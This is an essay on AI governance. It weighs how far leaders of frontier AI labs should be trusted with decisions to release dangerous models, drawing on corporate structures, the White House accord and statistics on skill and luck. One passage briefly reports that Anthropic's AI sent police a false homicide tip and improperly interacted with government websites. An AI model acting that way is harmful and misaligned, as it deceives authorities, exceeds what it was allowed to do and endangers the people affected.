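# How far AI governance should trust lab leaders with strong track records

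## Who makes the risk decisions at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta, and the AI division of SpaceX. At each of them, one person or a small group of founders has the largest say in which systems the company trains and releases. Most of these leaders have had remarkable careers. People who work on AI governance (the laws, institutions and company rules that steer the technology) disagree about how much those careers should count when so much depends on their decisions.

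The dispute is over frontier-risk decisions, which are decisions to train, release, hold back or stop a highly capable AI system when a mistake could severely harm people outside the company. For example, a company's own testers may find that a newly trained model gives unusually good help to someone trying to make a pathogen. Engineers add safeguards, and the testers think these will probably hold but can't be sure. Someone then has to decide whether to release the model while customers are waiting and a rival may launch next week.

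### OpenAI

At OpenAI, a model goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The group only advises. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate decides whether the model is safe enough, as Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

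OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule Altman on a release. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. The committee's present powers come from a restructuring in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance investors' interests with a stated public purpose. The foundation kept 26% of the equity and the right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI also agreed that the committee may require changes to safety procedures, up to and including halting a release. It may do so even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds, if it judges those thresholds too loose for that case.

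This is real stop authority, meaning the power to halt training or a release and not just to warn against it. But as Stokel-Walker describes it, the power covers releases, which leaves open who could halt a training run. And unless the committee steps in, Altman's decision stands and the model ships.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, finds it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" from that position. She still thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly handing out grants. OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board without a vote. Outsiders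 can't easily tell how well this works, since the company has to publish so little. A board can also have a legal power and be unable to use it effectively. The board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 had the right to do so, but he was back within days after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return.

The public benefit corporation form mainly protects directors. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, a board that gives up some profit for AI safety gains protection from lawsuits by angry investors. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone harmed by a reckless release could not. A board is therefore free to be careful, but one that isn't will rarely have to answer for it under this duty.

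### Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Since its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, it has had an arrangement that it calls "novel". Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version of the prospectus before pricing, lists five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
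| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share is an unusual form of dual-class stock. Companies with dual-class stock issue shares with unequal votes, usually so that founders can sell shares to the public and keep control. Of the American companies that went public in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon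 Musk*.

Founder shares usually carry extra votes, say ten each, so founders lose influence as they sell. Anthropic's founders keep their influence because new stock cannot dilute the Class F share, and they retain it however many ordinary shares they give away. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so together they own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and still 50.1% of the general vote.

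The seven are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to vote the share. If no majority forms, the share's votes split the way the Class A votes split. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days. It has no fixed end date, so five founders would have to leave before the control lapsed. With three left, any two who agreed could presumably direct a majority of the general vote.

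None of this existed before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described the plan as the first extra voting power that Anthropic's leaders would hold. Anthropic justifies the plan by who the co-founders are and what they have done, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a passage that Reuters reporters quote in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

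The founders' voting majority gives them less control than it suggests, because the general vote elects only three of the seven directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The trust has seats for five trustees, who must have no financial stake in the company, and one seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. The four trustees in late October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks the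 trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the trustees' backgrounds seem to support his view.

Counting board seats can also mislead, because a trust entitled to fill most of them may still lack a majority of votes. In late October one of the trust's seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's legal documents, reports that the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tied vote. Anthropic has since adopted a new charter, which may not include the tie-break.

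The trust's control over one of its four directors, the "designated" director, is also limited. If the trust picks that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, 凤凰网 reports. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq's rules allow this because the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt from the usual requirement for independent committee members.

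Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as letting the founders and employees, acting together, overrule the trust. Before the listing, the analyst loops found nothing in the old charter that let shareholders override the trust, but presumed that the unpublished trust agreement contained a way to dissolve the trust. Rijo notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) that Anthropic filed that agreement with the prospectus in October, along with a separate founders' agreement. If Mowshowitz is right, the employees' support could decide a serious dispute between the founders and the trust. In OpenAI's 2023 leadership dispute, employees sided with the chief executive.

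Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who decides whether to release a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board on such a release. The trust does not decide it either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German that appeared four days before the filing, credited the trust with the power to block major decisions. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. The old charter fits that reading, since it gave the trust advance notice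 of a few drastic steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but, as far as loops could tell, no veto over them.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, gave the final decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who then had to inform the board and the trust. The board now also has a safety and risk committee with two members: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Reuters named them but mentioned no power to halt a release like the one OpenAI's committee holds. A trustee who thought a model too dangerous could advise against releasing it. If that failed, she would have to persuade her fellow trustees to replace directors, and the new directors would have to overrule Amodei, by which time the model could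 easily have been released.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

The other large companies have simpler structures, with fewer people in a position to object. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, but it is a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule him. Pichai answers to an ordinary board, which answers to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose shares carry ten votes each and have given them a narrow majority of the votes. Alphabet is a traditional for-profit corporation, as Lévesque notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), with no public benefit duty and no trust.

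Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and his shares carry most of the votes, so directors who defied him would be defying the person who elects them. Elon Musk is in much the same position at SpaceX, where he has long controlled most of the votes. SpaceX took over his AI company, xAI, in early 2026. People at either company can argue with the leader or resign, but they can't outvote him.

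Lévesque, who compared Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, concludes that legal form makes little difference because all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. This conclusion is sweeping, but it rightly draws attention to who can stop a particular decision, whatever the company's founding documents say about its mission.

### Degrees of deference

Deference here means letting a leader's judgment settle a decision without requiring anyone else's agreement. In practice it comes in degrees, though people often argue as if one either trusts Altman or Amodei or doesn't. The degrees are roughly as follows.

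1. **Full discretion.** The leader decides, and need not consult anyone first.
2. **Advice.** The leader must hear from someone, such as a safety team, and may then ignore them.
3. **Audit.** Someone independent examines the evidence and reports to the board, a regulator or the public. The leader still decides, but ignoring a bad report now has a price.
4. **Second approval.** Nothing happens until a person or body that the leader cannot dismiss has agreed.
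5. **Public authority.** A government body takes the decision and the company can only apply. American drug companies live with this: they may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

Under checks up to and including an audit, a determined leader can go ahead with a release over every objection. Once a release requires a second approval, one other party's doubt is enough to stop it.

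OpenAI's arrangement for releases falls between those two steps. The Safety and Security Committee can block a release, which an auditor cannot, but the company does not need the committee's approval to go ahead. This matters most when the committee is busy, divided or badly informed, because the release then proceeds by default, whereas a required second approval would delay it.

Anthropic is harder to place. Judging by what it has published, its executives seem to make release decisions with advice, under a board they only partly control. It may be moving towards audit. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic accepts "embedded evaluators", testers who would work inside the company, but declines to slow development unless the whole industry does. At Meta and SpaceX, voting control gives the leader close to full discretion over the final decision, whatever internal reviews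 the companies run.

This scale doesn't include the power to dismiss a leader, although that is the power boards most often have. Dismissal applies to the person, not the decision. A director who thinks one release is a mistake, but could stop it only by removing a celebrated founder, will probably let it go ahead. That is a reason to consider stop authority separately, even at a company whose board could in theory remove anyone.

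The approval step can also differ between decisions. A company might require a second approval to release a model to the public, but not to train a larger one or have the model work on the company's own research.

### How frontier-risk decisions differ from ordinary ones

Companies routinely defer to their chief executives, and for good reason, since someone who knows the business can act faster than a committee. Under the business judgment rule, American courts also generally won't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. If a chief executive raises the price of a subscription, the company can see the effect on sales within weeks. If the idea was bad, the company loses some money and restores the old price, and everyone has learned something about the chief executive's judgment on pricing.

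Decisions about frontier risk are rare. A company may launch dozens of products in a year, but only a few will involve a model that could plausibly do severe harm. Leaders therefore get little practice at making these decisions, and observers have few cases to judge leaders by.

The feedback is also poor. When a dangerous release turns out well, it is hard to know whether the leader judged the risk correctly or got lucky. Suppose each release has a 1 in 100 chance of ending in catastrophe under a careless leader and a 1 in 1,000 chance under a careful one. After twenty releases, the careless leader still has an 82% chance of having had no catastrophes, compared with 98% for the careful one. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish them, though one is ten times as dangerous as the other. Near misses would help if the company noticed and reported them. Some harms would also take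 months or years to surface, and investigators might never trace them to the model.

If a price rise fails, the loss falls on the company's owners, who chose to take that chance. If a released model helps someone start an epidemic, the harm falls on people who neither own nor run the company. The owners can lose no more than they put in, so beyond a certain size, further damage costs them nothing more as owners. Anthropic went into its listing with an expected value of about $1.5 trillion, a huge sum to lose, but in the same filing it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A leader may care deeply about the victims, but they had no say in choosing that leader or releasing the model.

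Some of these errors are also permanent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can shut off access, though by then a user may already have obtained what they wanted. But if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them and no one can recall the copies. Theft of the weights has the same result.

Withholding a model is usually easier to undo than releasing it, since the company can still release it later. Leaders reply that delay also does permanent harm, because a less careful rival may take the lead. Anthropic makes a version of this case to investors. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that its plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build such AI. That may well be true, but it also means that the person judging the danger of the next model runs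 a company that believes it must keep going.

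## Three views on how far lab leaders should be trusted

People who argue about frontier-risk decisions take three broad positions. Some would defer to leaders with strong track records, meaning the past results credited to them, such as products, company growth, correct forecasts and kept promises. Others would keep the leaders in charge only if outsiders can check their work and stop them. A third group thinks the companies shouldn't make these decisions at all. People don't always hold just one of these positions. Dario Amodei's company has asked investors to accept lasting control by its founders, while Amodei has asked governments for stricter rules on companies like his.

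### Deference to proven leaders

The people who run a frontier lab see test results before outsiders do, know which safeguards broke on earlier models, and can ask the engineer who built a safeguard how it might fail. An outside body often works from a summary that the lab has written. If a release decision depends on such details, it seems sensible to leave it to the people who know them. Leaders who have overseen several generations of models have at least shown that they can get them built.

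Anthropic makes a claim of this kind when it describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped" stewards. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report on the leaked prospectus carried by The Jerusalem Post, gives some of the history behind the claim. The seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since, and some of them met more than a decade ago. Anthropic told investors that its culture is "low-ego" and "truth-seeking". Its listing spreads power over the seven, who can outvote their chief executive on how to use the founders' share, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk.

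This history gives investors decent evidence of the seven's loyalty to a purpose, but much weaker evidence of how accurately they can estimate the danger of a new model, which is a separate skill. Old colleagues also tend to share assumptions, so their seven votes may reflect fewer than seven independent opinions.

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, offers a theory in favour of founder control, an arrangement in which founders hold enough votes or board power that others cannot overrule or remove them. It starts with an entrepreneur who sincerely believes that her plan will earn more than the market rate of return. Investors may not see why, either because she knows things she can't convey to them or because they know the same things and disagree with her about what follows. Goshen and Hamdani call the extra value she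 sees in the plan her idiosyncratic vision.

Suppose a founder's plan needs seven years and looks bad in the third. If investors have the votes, they might well cancel it or replace her, which would be reasonable given what they know. If she has the votes, the plan continues. Investors pay less for shares in such a company, since a founder whom nobody can remove may turn out to be wrong, lazy or dishonest. Goshen and Hamdani think the bargain can still be a good one, because when the founder's vision succeeds, every shareholder gains in proportion to their holding. But in self-dealing, the controller takes something that the other shareholders don't get. Goshen and Hamdani therefore want the law to protect a founder's freedom to run the business while guarding the other shareholders against self-dealing.

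The theory extends readily to AI. Founders might hold back a finished model because of a danger that investors can't see or don't believe in, and secure control would let them do so even while a rival's sales rose. Anthropic warned buyers of its shares about a similar possibility, saying its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests".

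But Goshen and Hamdani were writing about founders and investors, and investors choose to buy shares at a price that reflects the founder's power. The people whom a released model might harm make no such choice and get no discount. Investors can also diversify. A fund that backs twenty visionary founders can do very well if one is spectacularly right and the other nineteen lose everything. When a release could be catastrophic, though, the public loses if even one of twenty lab leaders is wrong.

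Venture capitalists make a more practical case for founders. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Why We Prefer Founding CEOs* (2010) that the best founding chief executives know their company thoroughly, have the moral authority to change its direction, and are committed to it for the long term. He thought hired executives often lack these advantages. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, added in *Founder Mode* (2024) that founders can harm their companies by following the usual advice to hire good people and leave them alone.

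Moral authority matters for safety because cancelling a release disappoints customers, salespeople and the engineers who built the model, and a founder can probably survive that more easily than a hired successor could. Kinnard (2026) reports in *'We can't stifle it'* that Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a new model's rollout halted over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, and said the next day that his company's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". Still, Horowitz and Graham were writing about how to build a valuable company, and both are investors, who compete to be liked by founders.

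Protection from investors may not make a company more careful, either. The Reuters reporters cite Meta as a warning. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg's voting power protected him from those shareholders.

The remaining argument for deference is that the alternatives may be worse. A committee or an agency may be slow, badly informed or exposed to political pressure. If it has to satisfy a large and divided public, it may adopt crude rules that everyone can understand, which could block a safe model and approve a dangerous one. Altman raised a related political worry in an August 2026 interview, saying that people frightened by the scale of the risks may come to feel that society should "trade off a lot of liberty for safety"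 (reported in Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

### The White House accord

Deference became something like federal policy on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

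NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that, among other terms, each company is to keep "robust internal controls", work with an independent outside auditor who assesses whether the controls are working, and set up a board committee to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. It adds that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. As NPR and Basu describe the terms, a company could release a model even after a damning audit. On the scale of deference, the accord therefore includes an audit but not a second approval.

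The politicians involved were open about how little the accord compels companies to do. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the commitments "are voluntary on behalf of the industry" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and gave two reasons to rely on it: the companies themselves are at stake if something goes wrong, and they would be "policing each other". Kinnard adds a third reason from the same day, that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide some regulation.

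Trump's first reason has some merit, since a company that caused a disaster might not survive. But the public could lose far more than the owners, whose losses are capped. The second reason is weaker. Rivals would be glad to expose one another's failures, but they can't see inside one another's labs and couldn't stop a release even if they could. The Justice Department and the FBI investigate and prosecute mostly after the damage is done.

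Several people at the meeting defended the arrangement by pointing to the companies' responsibility. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang and Zuckerberg had already stressed each company's duty to make its own products safe, while playing down fears of runaway AI. The engineering professor Shri Narayanan made a better argument when he told NPR that companies need room to innovate and that some of that innovation goes into making models safer and more secure.

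The policy soon became a little less permissive. The signatories had left open turning the steps into law "over time". On 4 October Trump announced a federal Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and had improperly interacted with government websites. The White House then declared that companies must report security incidents and remedy any harm, and the force warned that this was "not optional". *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls the warning a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after Trump had endorsed a voluntary system. But these duties apply only after something has gone wrong, so company leaders still decide what to release.

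VandeHei and Allen also describe leaders making choices that governments usually make through taxes and spending. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a fund for public benefit. Musk has promised every American child a share of SpaceX, and Altman has suggested giving the government 5% of OpenAI. VandeHei and Allen find no precedent for such power over society since the robber barons, the industrialists who dominated the American economy in the late nineteenth century.

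### Conditional trust

Some lab leaders say they have more power than they should. In February 2025 Demis Hassabis said that the people leading the technology carry a huge amount of responsibility, "probably too much", and that society needs to think about what governing bodies it wants. He has suggested new international institutions for governments to monitor AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN or the International Energy Agency. *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) reports this along with Amodei's remark that almost every decision he makes feels "balanced on the edge of a knife".

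On the conditional view, leaders choose what to build and when to propose a release, and they contribute what they know, but someone else must be able to verify what they report and refuse the release if the evidence is bad. Amodei is the most prominent supporter of this view among lab leaders. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, summarises the three requests in Amodei's September 2026 essay as mandatory outside evaluation at every frontier lab, common rules for all labs in democratic countries, and coordination with China. When Amodei signed the White House accord, he called it only "a start".

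Anthropic's structure includes an element of conditional trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees are meant to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. A company that relied only on its founders' judgment would have had no reason to create the trust.

The best argument for conditional trust is that a reviewer can be useful even if they are less reliable than the leader. If a leader wrongly passes 1 in 10 dangerous models, a reviewer wrongly passes 3 in 10, and their mistakes are unrelated, then requiring both to approve a release lets through only 3 in 100 dangerous models. The drawback is that the reviewer will also reject some safe models, which usually delays their release.

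The value of a reviewer depends largely on the reviewer's mistakes being unrelated to the leader's. A reviewer who reads the same test results, was trained in the same way and hopes to be hired by the lab will tend to miss what the leader misses. If the reviewer misses everything the leader misses, 10 in 100 dangerous models still get through.

Lab leaders who worry about concentrated power also disagree about how to prevent it. In the August interview Altman said he feared that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, yet he disagreed with Amodei's push for more government regulation. He wants society's choices to steer the technology, an attractive idea that doesn't identify anyone who could refuse a release. Zuckerberg told an interviewer in January 2025 that AI is safest when it is "pretty equally distributed", and his remedy was open-source models. These do take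 power away from any single company, but nobody can recall their weights once they are published, so somebody still has to decide whether the frontier risk of releasing them is acceptable.

Competition makes the conditions hard to keep. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023, told Pillay that AI teams had more than once had to "cut corners and skip steps" to launch before a rival. If one lab accepts a strict reviewer and another doesn't, only the first is delayed. Anthropic's reluctance to slow down alone is therefore understandable, but it means that whether the most safety-minded company slows down depends on whether the least willing one does.

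### Taking the decision away from the leaders

Karpf's reply to Amodei's essay is more generous than its subtitle, *Not Dario Amodei*, suggests. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, which he won't say of Altman or Musk. He also agrees with Amodei that the commercial race makes the dangers of AI worse. But he objects that Amodei wants the public to trust the AI industry to regulate itself.

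Karpf starts from Anthropic's commercial position. When he wrote, the company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that each proposal in the essay would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way.

Karpf also doubts the proposal for embedded evaluators, which Amodei supported by citing the supervisors who work inside banks. He replies that bank supervisors have influence because governments require them and can impose enormous fines, while the evaluators would have no such backing. He also sees a problem with pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar money from the same funders who are invested in Anthropic, they aren't independent. If they earn a fifth as much as equally skilled employees sitting beside them, they will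 eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. He prefers government enforcement and liability, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could hold AI companies liable far more aggressively than it does.

The passage about pay is the strongest part of the reply because it doesn't assume bad faith. It implies that honest evaluators will drift towards the company's view, and it explains why the mistakes of leaders and reviewers might not be independent. The complaint that the proposals benefit Anthropic is weaker, because a good rule can also benefit the company that proposes it. Karpf concedes that Amodei wants the government to mandate testing, so the two men are closer than the subtitle implies. Karpf objects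 most to voluntary monitoring, which the White House accord adopted twelve days later.

Delaying a share sale is also an imperfect test of sincerity. At the end of September, Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". By that test Altman did better than the leader Karpf trusts more. But according to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the same time, so it was still trying to raise money.

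Lévesque, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of concentrated power in the technology industry, uses AI companies' own founding statements to argue against leaving AI to them. She writes that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic all start from the premise that AI's impact on society is too important to leave to purely corporate incentives. But building AI takes so much capital that they must keep raising money, and she doubts that any of them can put the public first when that would cost them financially.

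The doubt is reasonable, though the pressure isn't equally strong everywhere. Lévesque notes that Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that the company had $131 billion in cash on hand, enough to survive a long delay to a release. It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and a company with that bill ahead of it will find it hard to wait.

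Others object that lab leaders make the decisions while the public carries the risk. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that developers' unsafe decisions have consequences "borne by the American people", and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would help. This objection applies even if every lab leader has excellent judgment, because people who have to live with a danger might reasonably want a say in it, just as patients want a say in an operation however good the surgeon is.

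Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares trust lab leaders least. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In the online supplement, under the heading *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, they tell policymakers not to give lab heads any influence, partly because they have concluded from public reports and private dealings that the executives at top AI companies, as of 2025, don't seem honest or law-abiding enough to make deals with.

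A larger part of their argument concerns power and would apply even to a leader of perfect character. If Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, they argue, the company and its partner Microsoft would resist and might replace him. If he succeeded, another company or country would carry on. A lab leader can therefore make things worse but has little power to improve them. They want a globally coordinated halt, designed with people who understand chips, data centres and the monitoring of foreign governments. They call AI developers competent managers but would give them no veto over efforts to stop their work.

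If policymakers needed to consult a lab leader, Yudkowsky and Soares say Hassabis is "probably" the least bad option. He is the only lab head they have seen consistently keep his word, and he seems to have made fewer destructive decisions than the others. They hold this view with low confidence and mean it only as a comparison, adding that some people found Hassabis frightening enough to start rival AI companies. They base the judgment on his record of keeping promises rather than his company's growth, but outsiders can't examine the dealings in which he kept them. The judgment doesn't change their advice, since even the most reliable person in an industry may not be reliable enough to be given this decision.

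Taking the decision away from the companies means giving it to someone else, and in 2026 the obvious candidate, the US government, was reluctant to take it. Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, and said of cooperation with China, "Why would I want to do anything?" In 2025, Toner had already judged binding international agreements "more unrealistic than ever." The government can become more willing, as the reporting order in October suggests, and voters can replace it. For now, though, people who hold this view are mostly describing an authority that doesn't exist.

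### Good intentions and good judgment

Arguments about lab leaders often mix two kinds of trust. One is trust in their motives, meaning the belief that they want to avoid harming people and will make sacrifices to do so, and the other is trust in their ability to judge when harm is likely. Karpf's remarks about Amodei are mostly about motives, as are Yudkowsky and Soares's complaints about dishonesty. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, questioned some leaders' judgment when he told Pillay that they are "falling prey to wishful thinking" about controlling superintelligence.

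A sincere leader can still do great harm by being wrong. Suppose a leader promises to release a model only if he estimates the chance of catastrophe at below 1 in 1,000, and he always keeps that promise. If his estimates are ten times too low, a model just under his limit has an almost 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, and he is as dangerous as a careless leader. An investigator looking for bad faith would find no lies or broken promises.

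The problem gets worse with several labs. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered groups of well-meaning people, any one of whom can act alone. The person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. Suppose five leaders each have a similar dangerous model, and each independently has a 1 in 10 chance of sincerely mistaking it for safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 41%. Choosing leaders for their decency would not lower that chance, but requiring a second approval would, as long as the approver doesn't make the same mistakes.

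Most of the unusual arrangements at AI companies, such as Anthropic's trust and the public benefit corporation, address motives by making it easier for leaders to act on a danger they see. They do much less to help when a leader misses the danger, and founders' secure voting control may make that mistake harder to correct.

The distinction also affects what a track record can show. Keeping a promise that requires sacrifice is evidence about a leader's motives, while building a trillion-dollar company is evidence of some kinds of judgment, such as what products people will want and which engineers to hire. Building such a company is much less clearly evidence of judgment about rare and severe harm.

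### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, specifically how much say the public should have in a risk it bears. But much of it is about facts, and those parts of the three views can be tested.

One dispute is over whether success is evidence of good judgment. A strong record is a reason to defer to a leader if building a leading AI company takes lasting ability that carries over to safety decisions. A policymaker can learn little from the record if the success owed much to luck or to a different kind of ability. Supporters of deference need the link between success and judgment to be fairly strong. People who want conditions can accept a modest link, because they aren't relying on the leader alone.

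Success might also change a leader's judgment. Years of praise and of winning arguments against doubters could make him overconfident, or could teach him to recognise his limits. This question is separate from the first, since a founder may have had excellent judgment at thirty and lost some of it by fifty. If success often distorts judgment, and does so severely, an outstanding record could even be a reason for closer supervision.

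Founder control is also disputed. Goshen and Hamdani's theory implies that founders with secure control will carry out valuable plans that investors would have abandoned, but the Meta settlement suggests that the same security can let a founder ignore warnings for years. Any verdict depends on which results one counts, because a company can earn high returns for its shareholders while harming other people.

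The last dispute is whether overseers would do better than lab leaders. A flawed leader may still be better than a timid board, an auditor who wants a job at the company, or an agency that doesn't understand the technology. Taking the decision away from companies requires an overseer good enough to decide without the leader's judgment. The conditional view requires only an overseer with the power to refuse, enough knowledge to use it, and different blind spots from the leader's.

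## What past success reveals about a leader's judgment

### Skill, luck and regression to the mean

People who do extraordinarily well have usually been both skilled and lucky. In a crowded field many people have nearly the same skill, so the one who finishes first tends to have also had good timing or a rival who made a mistake. On the next attempt they are still skilled but their luck probably won't be as good, so the result is usually good without being extraordinary. Extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A founder whose second company does only fairly well may therefore be just as able as before.

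How far results fall back toward the average depends on their reliability (r), the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between people rather than luck. The best guess is that the next result will be r times as far above average as the last one. The next result should therefore match the last if luck plays no part (r = 1), while a record holds no information about the person if results are all luck (r = 0).

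Such distances are usually measured in standard deviations. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average, and only about 1 in 740 lie more than three above it. Suppose a chief executive's results are three standard deviations above average and r is 0.25. The best guess for a second, comparable venture is then 0.75 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 77% of executives but not exceptional.

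The estimate of the executive's skill falls back toward the average less than that. Results combine skill and luck, so they vary more from person to person than skill does. With r at 0.25, skill accounts for a quarter of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in results, so one standard deviation of skill is half the size of one standard deviation of results. An advantage of 0.75 standard deviations of results therefore equals 1.5 standard deviations of skill. In general, if someone's results are x standard deviations above average, the best estimate of their skill is √r × x standard deviations above average.

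A spectacular record is decent evidence of business skill, even when luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in results. An executive with such a record can still be expected to be 1.5 standard deviations above average in skill, which is in the top 7%. People who admire lab leaders as company builders are therefore probably right to do so.

### From business skill to risk judgment

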